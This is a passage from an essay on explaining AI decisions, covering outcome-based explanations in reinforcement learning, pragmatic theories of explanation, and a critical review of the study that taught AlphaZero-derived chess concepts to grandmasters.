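In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) split the action value by future state, which works even with only one type of reward. They wanted explanations based on what a program intends, and they cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour are of this kind.

While the program learns its action values, it also learns what Yau and colleagues call a belief map, H. For each state s and action a, H(s, a) is a table with an entry for every state–action pair in the environment. The entry is the number of times that the program can expect to pass through that pair later on, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. Suppose that the program takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, where a* is the action with the highest value. It then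 makes two updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The table 1(s, a) has a one for the current state and action and zeros everywhere else. The second update adds this table where the ordinary update adds the reward, so it records a visit to that state and action.

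Because the two updates match, the map and the value always agree if both start at zero. This means that Q(s, a) equals the sum of the entries of H(s, a), each multiplied by the reward for its state and action. Yau and colleagues prove this by induction on the updates, assuming that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

A contrastive explanation then takes one subtraction:

G(s, a⁰, a¹) = H(s, a⁰) − H(s, a¹).

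Whatever the two futures share cancels out. The differences that remain account for the whole preference, since weighting G by the rewards gives exactly Q(s, a⁰) − Q(s, a¹). A main line with a number at the end may not account for all of it.

In a simplified game of blackjack, for example, the player holds 10 and the dealer shows a 7. The map for taking another card has most of its weight on high totals, because the program would keep drawing until it reached one. It peaks at 20 because so many cards count as ten. Subtracting the map for stopping shows that drawing gives the program access to these totals and avoids a likely loss.

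Yau and colleagues also trained a blackjack program badly, on a small, fixed set of past experience. It stopped drawing too early because, as its belief map showed, it greatly overestimated how often drawing would take it over 21. Simulating its future play would have shown what was going to happen, but not this false expectation. As with Davidson's man and the prowler, the program's expectation explains its choice.

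### What the impossibility proof rules out

Yau and colleagues claim that nobody can recover such intentions from an ordinary program after training. In the tiny environment they use for their proof, a program starts by going up to s₁ or down to s₂, and earns nothing for either step. In each of those states, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1, and both end the episode. The best total is therefore 2 by either route. A person who knows only that the start is worth 2 can't tell whether the program expects to pass through s₁ or s₂, although the belief maps for the two routes would differ.

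This also happened in their experiments. In one position of a game in which a taxi fetches a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two separate, equally good routes. Davidson discussed the human version of this problem. A person may have several good reasons for an act but act on only one of them. Davidson held that this reason is the one that caused the act, so we can't identify it by examining how good the reasons are.

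The proof shows that a value can't be turned back into the future it summarises, but it doesn't rule out explaining a program after training. Someone with access to the tiny environment can send the program up, look at its action values in s₁ and predict the rest. Ruggeri and colleagues do something similar on a larger scale. They first train a policy, then train models that explain it by estimating what will happen under it. A record made during training still has an advantage when the question is what the program learned to expect from its training, as with the bad blackjack player.

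The proof applies fully to AlphaGo's value network but not to its search. The search visits actual positions, so an explainer can save them and see which ones gave a move its high average. But the value network gives only a single number for the last position on each search path, and a 70% chance of winning could sum up any number of different futures.

### When the outcomes arrive

The method that Ruggeri and colleagues proposed in 2025 builds on all three earlier ones. They split an action value by time. If O_h(s, a) is the expected outcome h steps after taking action a in state s, then

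Q(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γ O₁(s, a) + γ² O₂(s, a) + …

The outcome can be a reward or an event, and for an event O_h is the probability that it happens at that step.

They tried this on a taxi that has to fetch a passenger without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit, and one move in ten fails because of traffic. Starting with 10 units, the taxi would probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would go to the petrol station first and would not pick anyone up before about step 18. Each explanation describes only one future, but comparing the two reveals a threshold in the policy, which someone could use to predict what the taxi will do with 8 units. So a person can learn something reusable from outcomes alone, if they see them for two well-chosen starting points.

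Ruggeri and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones. The errors were tiny on average, but the largest was about 0.28 for actions the policy chose and about 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. A contrastive explanation needs predictions for unchosen actions as much as for chosen ones, so in rare cases its account of what the rival action would have led to may be badly wrong.

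The more recent *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) also compares actions, but to choose between them rather than explain them. Its models learn only how the futures of different actions differ and ignore whatever would happen anyway. This is enough to recover how much better or worse each action is than a common baseline. The result supports the idea that, at least for a program choosing an action, the differences between outcomes contain everything relevant to the choice.

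### In whose words?

The main objection to the outcome-based account is that somebody has to describe the outcome, and the description reintroduces concepts. All these methods depend on a vocabulary. Van der Waa and colleagues train classifiers for predefined terms, Juozapaitis and colleagues require reward types that are "semantically meaningful", and Ruggeri and colleagues let users define the events. Outcome-based methods are not peripheral to the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain actions by expected states and 10 that explain them by expected rewards.

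Yau and colleagues come closest to explaining moves without concepts. A blackjack state is just a few numbers, so people can read the belief map directly. But chess has far too many positions for a table with an entry for each, so they suggest building the map over concepts, which a program could detect in a network's internal activations. One could then explain a chess move by saying it will lead to a pinned knight, meaning a knight that cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it.

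Describing the outcome as a pinned knight does not by itself concede the concept-based account. Its defenders may object that a pinned knight is a compact feature that recurs in countless games. But Davidson held that any explanation of an act by its reasons has to fit a description of the act. The man's reasons fit "turning on the light" but not "alerting the prowler". The concept-based account also requires a feature that marks which situations call for the move, whereas the pinned knight is the result of the move. A player who hears about it knows what White is aiming for, but can't tell from it when the same move would work again.

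If we remove the words from an explanation and show only the final board, we can see how much the words contributed. The smothered mate is still fully explained, because the rules define checkmate. If the line stops in the middle of the game, the listener sees only a board and a numerical evaluation, and has to work out what is good about the position. He could learn this from the phrase "pinned knight", but only because pinned knights are usually bad for their owner, which is a generalisation about many games. So the outcome-based account can explain forced lines without relying on concepts, but it needs them for a move like AlphaGo's. Those concepts concern which positions are good rather than when to play the move.

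Fixing the vocabulary in advance can also make an explanation give the wrong reason. Suppose van der Waa's grid had no term for traps, and the program made a detour to avoid one. If the detour also happened to avoid the forest, the explanation would mention the forest, which had nothing to do with the program's choice. Go players' vocabulary grew out of moves that people already understood, so this mistake is most likely with moves that surprise them.

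## The purpose-based account: adequacy depends on what the listener must do

Unlike the concept-based and outcome-based accounts, the purpose-based account makes an explanation's adequacy depend on the listener. An explanation is adequate if it equips him for what he has to do next. Two people who ask about the same move may therefore need different explanations, one a concept and the other a line of play. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes explaining as something that someone does for someone else, and therefore as following the rules of conversation.

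In 1958 the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson described a fatal carriage accident that a physician might attribute to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake block, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded from such cases that the relevance relation itself changes with the context. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) argue more simply in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* that all four speakers cite parts of the same causal story, each choosing the part their likely audience can use. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the internal injuries would not help. On their account, an explanation must always cite something the event depended on, which also answers the complaint that van Fraassen set no limit on relevance.

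### Scoring an explanation by what the listener does with it

Harding and colleagues turn this into a formal model. A listener has asked why something happened and is unsure which of several situations w is the real one. Each situation consists of a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how they depend on one another, and the values of those variables. When the listener hears an answer m of the form "because X", he rules out every situation in which X was not a cause, and keeps the rest in proportion to what he believed before:

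P₀(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × [1 if m is true in w, otherwise 0].

He then chooses an action. R(a, w) is the reward for action a in situation w, and π₀(a | m) is the probability that he takes action a after hearing m. A speaker who knows the real situation and wants to help can therefore work out what each answer is worth to him:

U(m, w) = Σₐ π₀(a | m) R(a, w).

She picks the answer with the highest U(m, w) − Cost(m), where the cost covers the effort of producing and understanding it. A more sophisticated listener also considers why she chose that answer. If Charlie is cross with Bob, and Alice says it is because Bob was late, Bob can infer that forgetting Charlie's birthday was not to blame, since Alice would have mentioned it. If π(a | m) describes what this listener does, the score of an explanation is

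Goodness(m, w) = Σₐ π(a | m) R(a, w) − Σₐ π_prior(a) R(a, w).

The second sum is what he would have earned without any explanation, so a harmful explanation has a negative score.

In their main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks Alice why it burned down. He knows about the roof and the drought but not which of them causes fires, and he is wondering whether to replace his own roof. His rewards are as follows.

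| | Thatch alone causes fires | Drought alone does | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Harding and colleagues start Bob with equal probabilities for the four columns. If he always took the option with the higher expected reward, he would replace his roof without asking anyone. To see the score change, suppose instead that he gives 70% to drought alone and 10% to each of the others. Keeping the roof has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so he keeps it.

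In fact both causes were needed, so keeping the roof earns him −1. If Alice says "because it was thatched", Bob learns that drought alone wasn't the cause, so he replaces his roof and gets 0. Her explanation scores 0 − (−1) = 1. "Because of the drought" is just as true, but Bob would still keep his roof, so it scores 0.

Speakers often don't know what the listener has to decide, so Harding and colleagues propose a stand-in for that decision, called the manipulation game. The listener picks one variable to change, and the score is the probability, across possible background conditions, that changing it would change the outcome. Suppose there is a drought 60% of the time and 10% of houses have thatch. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, which scores 0.6, while ending the drought helps only thatched houses and scores 0.1. The speaker should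 therefore cite the roof. If either is enough to cause a fire, the roof scores 0.4 and the drought 0.9, so the speaker should cite the drought. People in experiments show the same pattern, preferring the unusual cause when both are needed and the usual one when either is enough.

The game rewards knowledge that holds up when conditions change, as the theory of what-if-things-had-been-different questions would predict. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard admit that their account needs more work to cover scientific enquiry, because a scientist who asks why may never face a concrete decision. The account also needs an extension to cover chess, because the dependence there isn't causal. They think the formalism can accommodate non-causal dependence, but haven't worked out how.

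### Inferences, use and skill

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, apply a similar idea to medical AI. They consider a system explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences required for a given purpose. Anyone who calls a system explainable should therefore specify the audience, the purpose, the inferences required, the information needed to draw them, and who will supply it.

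Their test case is a model from a Beijing hospital that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. It was 88% accurate on patients from outside its training data, and it is simple, combining only nine inputs in a linear formula. The model is highly explainable for neuroscientists who want to compare its correlations with earlier findings, because they can do so easily. It is not fully explainable for a physician deciding whether to use it at a hospital with different patients, because she has to infer whether the same correlations will hold there. Some of the inputs measure activity in a brain network that also varies with childhood poverty, depression and antidepressants, and nobody knows how much this matters after a brain injury.

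The purpose that counts for Nyrup and Robinson is the one that matters in the conversation about the system, which may differ from what the listener happens to want. This separates them from Harding and colleagues, who score an explanation by the listener's own goals. (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, have since refined the framework with ideas from research on AI literacy.)

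Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, would rather stop looking for a definition of explanation in AI. He is replying to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who held that standard theories of scientific explanation apply to neural networks however complex they are. On one of those theories, one explains an output by listing all the network's weights and the input, from which the output follows. Páez objects that the weights of one network are particular facts rather than general laws, and that somebody who saw them all would still not know how the inputs relate to the output. (He also argues that nobody can verify the weights, which is hardly true of developers who have the network in front of them.)

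He argues that people want understanding from explanations, and that understanding shows in successful use. A person who understands a system can predict it, repair it or even game it. A simplified model that imitates the system, such as a small decision tree, is never exactly right, but it can be "true enough" for what its user has to do.

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart counts praiseworthy skills, rather than abilities in general, as pragmatic understanding. A radiologist who can spot tumours in X-rays has such a skill, because she learned it with effort and controls how she looks. Good eyesight is an ability, but people with better eyesight don't understand more because of it. Stuart also denies that practical understanding requires an intellectual grasp of one's method, partly because a four-year study of ecologists found that their skills often came before anyone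 had spelled out the method.

On this view, a Go player who had learned through practice to pick the right boards in Biddulph's test would understand something, even if he couldn't explain his choices. A player who copied an engine's moves would win games without this understanding. Stuart thinks that AI, as a tool or a collaborator, can increase people's skills, but that no current or near-future system has this kind of understanding.

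### One move, four listeners

In the position below, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's. An engine is playing White.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  k  .
7  .  p  .  q  .  p  p  p
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  r  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3  .  Q  .  .  .  .  .  P
2  P  .  .  .  .  P  P  .
1  .  .  .  .  R  .  K  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

The engine's queen takes the pawn on b7, although Black's queen on d7 can recapture. A strong player would quickly see why, but anyone who counts material will be surprised.

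Black himself has to find a reply. If he takes the queen, White's rook moves to e8 and gives checkmate, because the black queen no longer guards that square and the king's own pawns block its escape. If he moves his queen to d8 instead, e8 stays guarded and he has lost only a pawn. These two short lines are all he needs. Say that being mated is worth −10 to him and losing a pawn −1. If he was about to take the queen, the lines score 9, the difference between the two outcomes. A grandmaster playing Black might get the same 9 from the words "back rank", because she would work out the lines herself.

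A student who watches the game will play other games next week, and Black's two lines could mislead her. She might conclude that a queen on b7 is safe, or that giving up a queen for a pawn is often good. She needs to look for a king that can't escape its back rank and a single piece guarding that rank, and then for a way to lure that piece away. The missing escape is essential, because if Black's h-pawn were on h6, the king could answer the rook's check by moving to h7, and White would have wasted the queen.

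The engine's developer has to decide whether the program needs fixing, and for that needs a record of what its search examined. The lines and the concept are not much use here, because they would be just as true of the move if a bug had made the engine overlook Black's capture. An engine with that bug would also take on b7, since it would evaluate the move as winning a pawn for nothing. The record would show whether the search reached the checkmate or never included the capture.

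Suppose a chess official has to decide whether to let the engine settle unfinished games. He can learn very little from one clever queen move, however well somebody explains it. Like the physician at the new hospital, he has to infer how often the engine will be right in the kinds of positions players leave unfinished. He needs test results on such positions and an account of where the engine tends to fail. In a case that Nyrup and Robinson describe, clinicians using a tool to detect sepsis didn't ask what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call such explanations institutional and argue for them in medicine over explanations of individual decisions.

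### A falsehood that works

If explanations are judged by their success, a convincing falsehood might count as adequate. Harding and colleagues' score partly addresses this worry because it uses the actual rewards, not those the listener expects. Suppose drought alone caused the fire, but Alice blames the thatch. Bob replaces his roof needlessly, and her answer scores −1 however persuasive he found it.

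But a falsehood can also lead to the right action. If thatch alone was enough and Alice says it took thatch and drought together, Bob still replaces his roof, and the false answer scores 1, just as a true one would. The best reply is that the falsehood becomes harmful when Bob has more decisions to make. If he were also wondering whether to move away from the drought, her answer would make him move needlessly, while the full truth would let him stay. So the account gives truth more weight when a listener has many uses for an explanation than when they have only one decision to make.

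Nyrup and Robinson discuss a harder case, in which an AI system predicts that a patient will not come out of a coma and relatives who believe in astrology ask why. If the only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, an explanation based on the positions of the stars counts as good. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but they reply that coherence is rarely the only purpose, and that anyone who thinks the relatives deserve the truth can argue for that directly, on ethical grounds.

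Whether this concession is acceptable depends on who chooses the purpose. The chess official wants to decide correctly, so a false story about the engine's reliability would be inadequate for him even if it reassured him. A company selling the engine might prefer to treat reassurance as the purpose. We can use the purpose-based account to identify this disagreement, but not to resolve it.

### Does this only move the dispute?

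A defender of the concept-based account may say that the student's case supports this account, because a listener who faces new positions needs something that transfers to them. The dispute over whether an explanation should name a concept or show the outcome then continues as a dispute about what the listener's purposes require.

Harding and colleagues can reply that the listener's task also determines how general the explanation should be. In one of their examples, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. Bob wants to know which targets to buy for a demonstration. If he hears "because it is scarlet", he will buy targets in too few colours, and if he hears "because it is coloured", he will buy blue ones that the pigeon ignores. "Because it is red" is right for him. The concept-based account also calls for a reusable feature, but in this model the right breadth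 follows from what Bob has to do. The model also explains why Black, who had one move to make, did not need a reusable feature.

The objection still has some force. In the roof example, Harding and colleagues assume that whatever causes fires in the neighbour's house also causes them in Bob's, and that Alice and Bob both know this. A chess student can't assume that two positions are alike in the way that matters, because finding that out is most of her problem.

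A general rule doesn't guarantee that she will manage it either. Páez cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and others, which tested whether people could identify the decisive factor behind a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. People who saw only how the advice would have changed in a different case did no better on either task than people given no explanation. People given rules were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the advice. Which explanations transfer to new situations is therefore partly an empirical question, and the results may differ for chess players.

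The formal model is also limited for machines' most surprising moves because it assumes that the listener already knows all the variables and is unsure only how they are related. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener had never considered. If move 37 depended on a feature of the board that no Go player had thought of, an explanation that introduced that feature might be the most valuable one available, but the model could not yet score it.

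## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

A machine might outplay people because it knows something they don't, or only because it calculates more. If it only calculates more, people can learn little from its surprising moves beyond the lines themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether AlphaZero's moves contain concepts that people lack and can learn. The paper is the journal version of the preprint that defined a concept as a unit of knowledge. It describes how to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and an attempt to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

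Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman play: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with what people already know, and knowledge that people don't have. They study the last two together and call both superhuman knowledge. But computing power is hard to set aside, because AlphaZero searches before every move.

### Leaving a promising attack

In one position from the preprint by Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king on f8. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook (Rxh5), and a grandmaster in the study chose that move too. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, which puts the queen on White's back row, far from the black king.

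The outcome-based answer to "why Qc1 rather than Rxh5?" is that, according to AlphaZero, White keeps an advantage after Qc1 but not with any other plan. The idea behind the line is to regroup White's pieces on the queenside, the half of the board away from Black's king. This seems wrong to a human player because it takes the pressure off the king and is slow enough to give Black time to prepare.

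The idea makes the line easier to follow because it helps a player understand the queen's purpose on c1. But many attacks on a weakened king succeed, and a player can't learn from either the line or the idea when to abandon one. Schut and colleagues describe the underlying concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any label like this oversimplifies it. They therefore teach it through example positions, which they select with a vector.

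### Finding a vector

AlphaZero's search works much like AlphaGo's and produces a tree of possible continuations. One path through the tree is the line AlphaZero prefers, and others are lines it rated lower or visited less. Schut and colleagues compare the preferred line with several of these worse lines and look for a pattern in the network's activations that is consistently stronger along the preferred line.

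At each layer, the network turns a board into a long list of numbers, its activations. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activations after t moves of a worse line that branches off at step j. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃.

The product v · z is the concept's score on a board. T is the length of the line. T̃, usually T − 5, is the last step at which a worse line may branch off, so that every worse line runs for several moves. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. The method minimizes this sum to push most entries to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept.

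A network with only three activations per board shows how this works. The numbers are invented.

| | After move 1 | After move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred line | (2, 5, 1) | (3, 6, 1) |
| Worse line | (2, 3, 4) | (4, 4, 1) |

The second activation is higher on the preferred line at both steps. The first is equal and then lower, and the third is lower and then equal. If we require the preferred line to score at least 1 more each time, the smallest solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0), which ignores everything except the second activation. (Without a required margin, a vector of zeros would satisfy all the inequalities, so some condition has to exclude it.)

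When a plan is good because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, the method reverses the inequality. Schut and colleagues discard pairs of lines with similar evaluations and visit counts, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

Both lines start from the same board, so the inequalities compare only later boards. A vector therefore describes how the positions AlphaZero's plan leads to differ from those reached by worse plans, and contains no direct cue for recognising the starting position. It is a compact feature that can recur in many games, as the concept-based account requires, but the method derives it entirely from comparing outcomes, so it combines the two accounts.

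### Where to look for something new

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) had already shown that many human chess concepts can be decoded from AlphaZero's activations. To find concepts people lack, Schut and colleagues needed a part of the network that responds differently to AlphaZero's games than to human games.

The researchers took 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions that the network's activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In layer 23, which feeds into the choice of move, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. At the input, the counts were 728 and 730, so the difference didn't arise because AlphaZero's positions were more varied to begin with. It suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, though the extra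 directions may not be anything a player could use. The researchers then concentrated their search for vectors on layers 19 and 23.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent evidence that the deep layers of chess networks are less human-like. In another network that plays at grandmaster level, early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. This is consistent with strong networks developing their own concepts, but also with deeper layers discarding information that is no longer needed for choosing a move.

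Schut and colleagues also selected positions where AlphaZero's move depended on something it had learned only when it was already very strong. To find them, they compared two versions of AlphaZero from different points in its training, 75 rating points apart, and kept the positions where the two chose different moves.

### Can another network learn it?

The layer has 16,384 activations per board, and one search tree supplies far fewer comparisons than that, so some vectors will fit the tree by accident and apply to no other position. Others will represent concepts that players already know. Two filters are meant to remove both kinds of vector.

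Schut and colleagues first test whether a vector is teachable. They search for other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scores higher on the vector than a worse line at every step. They call these positions prototypes and divide them at random into a training set and a test set. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that plays chess competently but hasn't learned the concept. They count the concept as unlearned if the student chooses the same best move as the full AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the positions. They train the student to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on the training positions, then check how often it chooses the same move as AlphaZero on the test positions.

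This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. For those that remained, a student needed 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level that would have taken it between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

A student might improve after training on any of AlphaZero's moves, because AlphaZero is stronger. Schut and colleagues therefore trained other students on positions drawn at random from AlphaZero's games. These students learned the concept positions more slowly than those trained on prototypes, as one would expect if the prototypes share something. But the prototype-trained students also did better on the random positions. So part of the prototypes' advantage may come from being better chess lessons in general, not from the particular concept they share.

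### Is it missing from human games?

The second filter tests for novelty. From AlphaZero's games and from human games, Schut and colleagues extract the main directions in which the activations vary. They then try to rebuild the concept vector from k directions of each kind and subtract the errors:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions.

If the errors were 0.30 and 0.25, for example, the score would be 0.05. A vector passes only if its score is positive for every value of k the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first one. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 were teachable, and 17 or 18 of those also counted as novel.

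The novelty filter is weaker evidence than the teachability filter. It compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could pass as novel. A tiny difference is enough to pass if it is always in the same direction. The comparison probably also favours AlphaZero's directions, because the concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games.

Neither filter shows that AlphaZero uses a vector when it chooses a move. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues amplified concept vectors inside the network and found that this changed its moves. They did this with vectors for strategic themes that people had already labelled, not with the newly discovered ones. The result is good evidence that the method can find vectors that influence play, but it leaves open whether each new one does.

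### Four players and thirteen concepts

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took the test, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a 2024 post on the chess site Lichess. The published scores are anonymous. Each player worked in three phases on three or four concepts that no other player was given.

1. The player tried to find the best move in four positions for each concept, without any teaching.
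2. The same positions came back, this time with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated.
3. The player tried to solve new positions for the same concepts.

Positions were randomly split between the first and third phases. The players never saw a name or label for the concept behind a position. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
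|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players did better the second time, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). (Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit a second score of 7 of 16. A score of 7 of 15 makes the gain about 9 points.) The paper reports that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, apparently counting the first set again when it returned with solutions. The table implies 24 to 31 different positions per player.

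Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. If the teaching had no effect and gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time. For such a small study, this is suggestive evidence that the teaching helped.

The paper's statistics look stronger than this. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But each change is a whole number of puzzles, and eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 can't have a standard error below about 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, and even that figure treats the three or four concepts taught to the same player as independent. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and want a larger one.

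The players commented favourably, calling ideas "clever" and "something new", and found some of the positions very complicated. After seeing AlphaZero's solution, one said the idea was very nice but hard to spot. That comment shows that a strong player can appreciate a move once he sees it, but it doesn't show whether he could find the next one.

### What practice alone could explain

The study had no human control group. Each player's score before the teaching served as the baseline, so anything else that changed between the two tests could have contributed to the gain.

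The improvement could be due to luck in how the puzzles were divided. For one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the first four positions and two of the second four. If he could have solved exactly two of those eight positions without any teaching, a random division would put both in the second set about 21% of the time. The score for a single concept is therefore very weak evidence of learning, although luck is a less convincing explanation for the total over all 13.

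A more serious possibility is that the players learned what sort of answer to expect. In the second phase, they saw many positions in which AlphaZero rejected a natural move for a quiet, surprising one. A player could conclude that his first thought was probably wrong. In the position with Qc1, just ruling out Rxh5 would improve his chances, even if he had learned nothing about regrouping pieces.

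Schut and colleagues recognise this problem, which they call priming. They reply that top players routinely look for unobvious ideas and so are probably harder to prime than weaker players. That is plausible for chess in general, but the players had to match AlphaZero's choices in particular, and even a world champion could pick up some of its habits from a dozen examples. The paper suggests, for instance, that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. A player who noticed this would have learned something reusable, but it would be a general lesson about style, much broader than any of the 13 vectors.

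This broader lesson is more likely because the positions had no labels. A player who studied 12 positions for three concepts had to work out which ones belonged together, and it is easier to notice what all 12 have in common.

### A pawn on h6

The players may also have missed moves in the first phase even when they knew the relevant concept. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* suggests that grandmasters often know an idea and see that it might apply, but reject the move because they overlook something later in the line. One of the study's positions is a good example.

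The grandmaster played 9.Be3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero prefers 9.Bg5, which provokes Black to push a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, reaching the same position as the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. In the line that Schut and colleagues give, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured there. When a black knight moves to g4, White takes it with a pawn instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop captures the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen, valued at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on h7.

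This is close to an ideal test for a what-if-things-had-been-different question. The two boards differ by one pawn, which decides whether the sacrifice works. A player who knows that has a better explanation of 9.Bg5 than the sequence of moves alone would provide, because the player knows which feature the sequence depends on.

But provoking a weakness is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They think the new part is how AlphaZero combines it with a queen sacrifice that brings only a long-term advantage. On the Lichess post's reading, the grandmaster may have known the idea and only been unable to calculate that the sacrifice works with the pawn on h6. One could test this by telling players beforehand about 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3 and asking whether it improves on 9.Be3. If they still chose 9.Be3, lacking the idea could hardly be the reason.

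The calculation objection explains the low scores before the teaching better than it explains the improvement. A grandmaster's calculating ability is unlikely to rise much between one set of puzzles and the next, but his sense of which odd moves deserve a long calculation could change. A defender of the concept-based account would say that knowing a concept gives a player this sense, whereas a sceptic could again attribute the change to priming.

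### What the two positions share

A second position illustrates the same concept. White's king is on b1, and AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2. In one continuation from Schut and colleagues, White pushes two pawns on the other side of the board, then gives up a pawn in front of its king with 26.b4. Players normally avoid such a sacrifice, but it gains space and opens the position at a bad time for Black. Four moves later White lets Black capture a knight on d5, and after 32.Bxa6 White is better.

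The line takes 12 moves to reach an evaluation that still needs explaining. After studying 21.Qd2, the grandmaster who had missed it gave a much shorter explanation: the queen stops a black knight from coming to e4, protects f4, and is better placed if White later pushes the pawn to b4. He explained the move by what it prevents and makes possible, in words any strong player would understand, but none of his reasons applies to 9.Bg5.

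Schut and colleagues say that in both positions White makes a quiet move that improves a piece's placement and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice. They also computed how the vector relates to vectors for known concepts, and found links with gaining space and with recapturing. But they concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common, or why AlphaZero would treat them as one concept.

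That is a problem for the strongest interpretation of the results. A description as broad as theirs fits many good moves and doesn't help a player recognize when to look for one. The vector may be more precise than the description, and the student networks could evidently learn from the positions it was used to select. It is much less certain that the grandmaster learned the same thing. His score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

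### Separating the examples from the concept

Both sides of the dispute can cite the study as support. The grandmasters saw only positions and AlphaZero's continuations, with no names or principles, so on the outcome-based account they needed no explanation beyond seeing what the moves led to. On the concept-based account, the lines worked because researchers had used a concept vector to select them. Seeing lines from several positions lets a learner discard whatever the positions don't share, which isn't possible with a single line. The players' scores on new positions then measured whether they had found the common feature.

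This study taught concepts by showing rather than naming them, then tested whether grandmasters could apply them to new positions. The results therefore count against the view that people need a name for a concept before they can use it. They don't count against the outcome-based account of why a move is good in its own position, because the new positions didn't test that.

Testing whether the shared concept mattered would require a second group of players who studied the same number of positions with AlphaZero's continuations, but chosen without a common vector. The positions would have to be equally difficult and their solutions equally surprising, so that the groups differed only in the concept. If both groups improved by the same amount, then practice, priming or a general feeling for AlphaZero's style would be enough to explain the gain. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison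 for the student networks, but they drew the positions at random and did not match them for difficulty.

Very few players are strong enough for the original test, so it would help to put each of them in both groups. With eight concepts, half the players would study the first four and the other half the remaining four, and everyone would take tests on all eight before and after. Priming should raise a player's scores on all eight concepts, while learning particular concepts should raise his scores mainly on the four he studied. It would also help to include positions where the natural move is best, because a player who had only learned to distrust his first thought would do worse on those.

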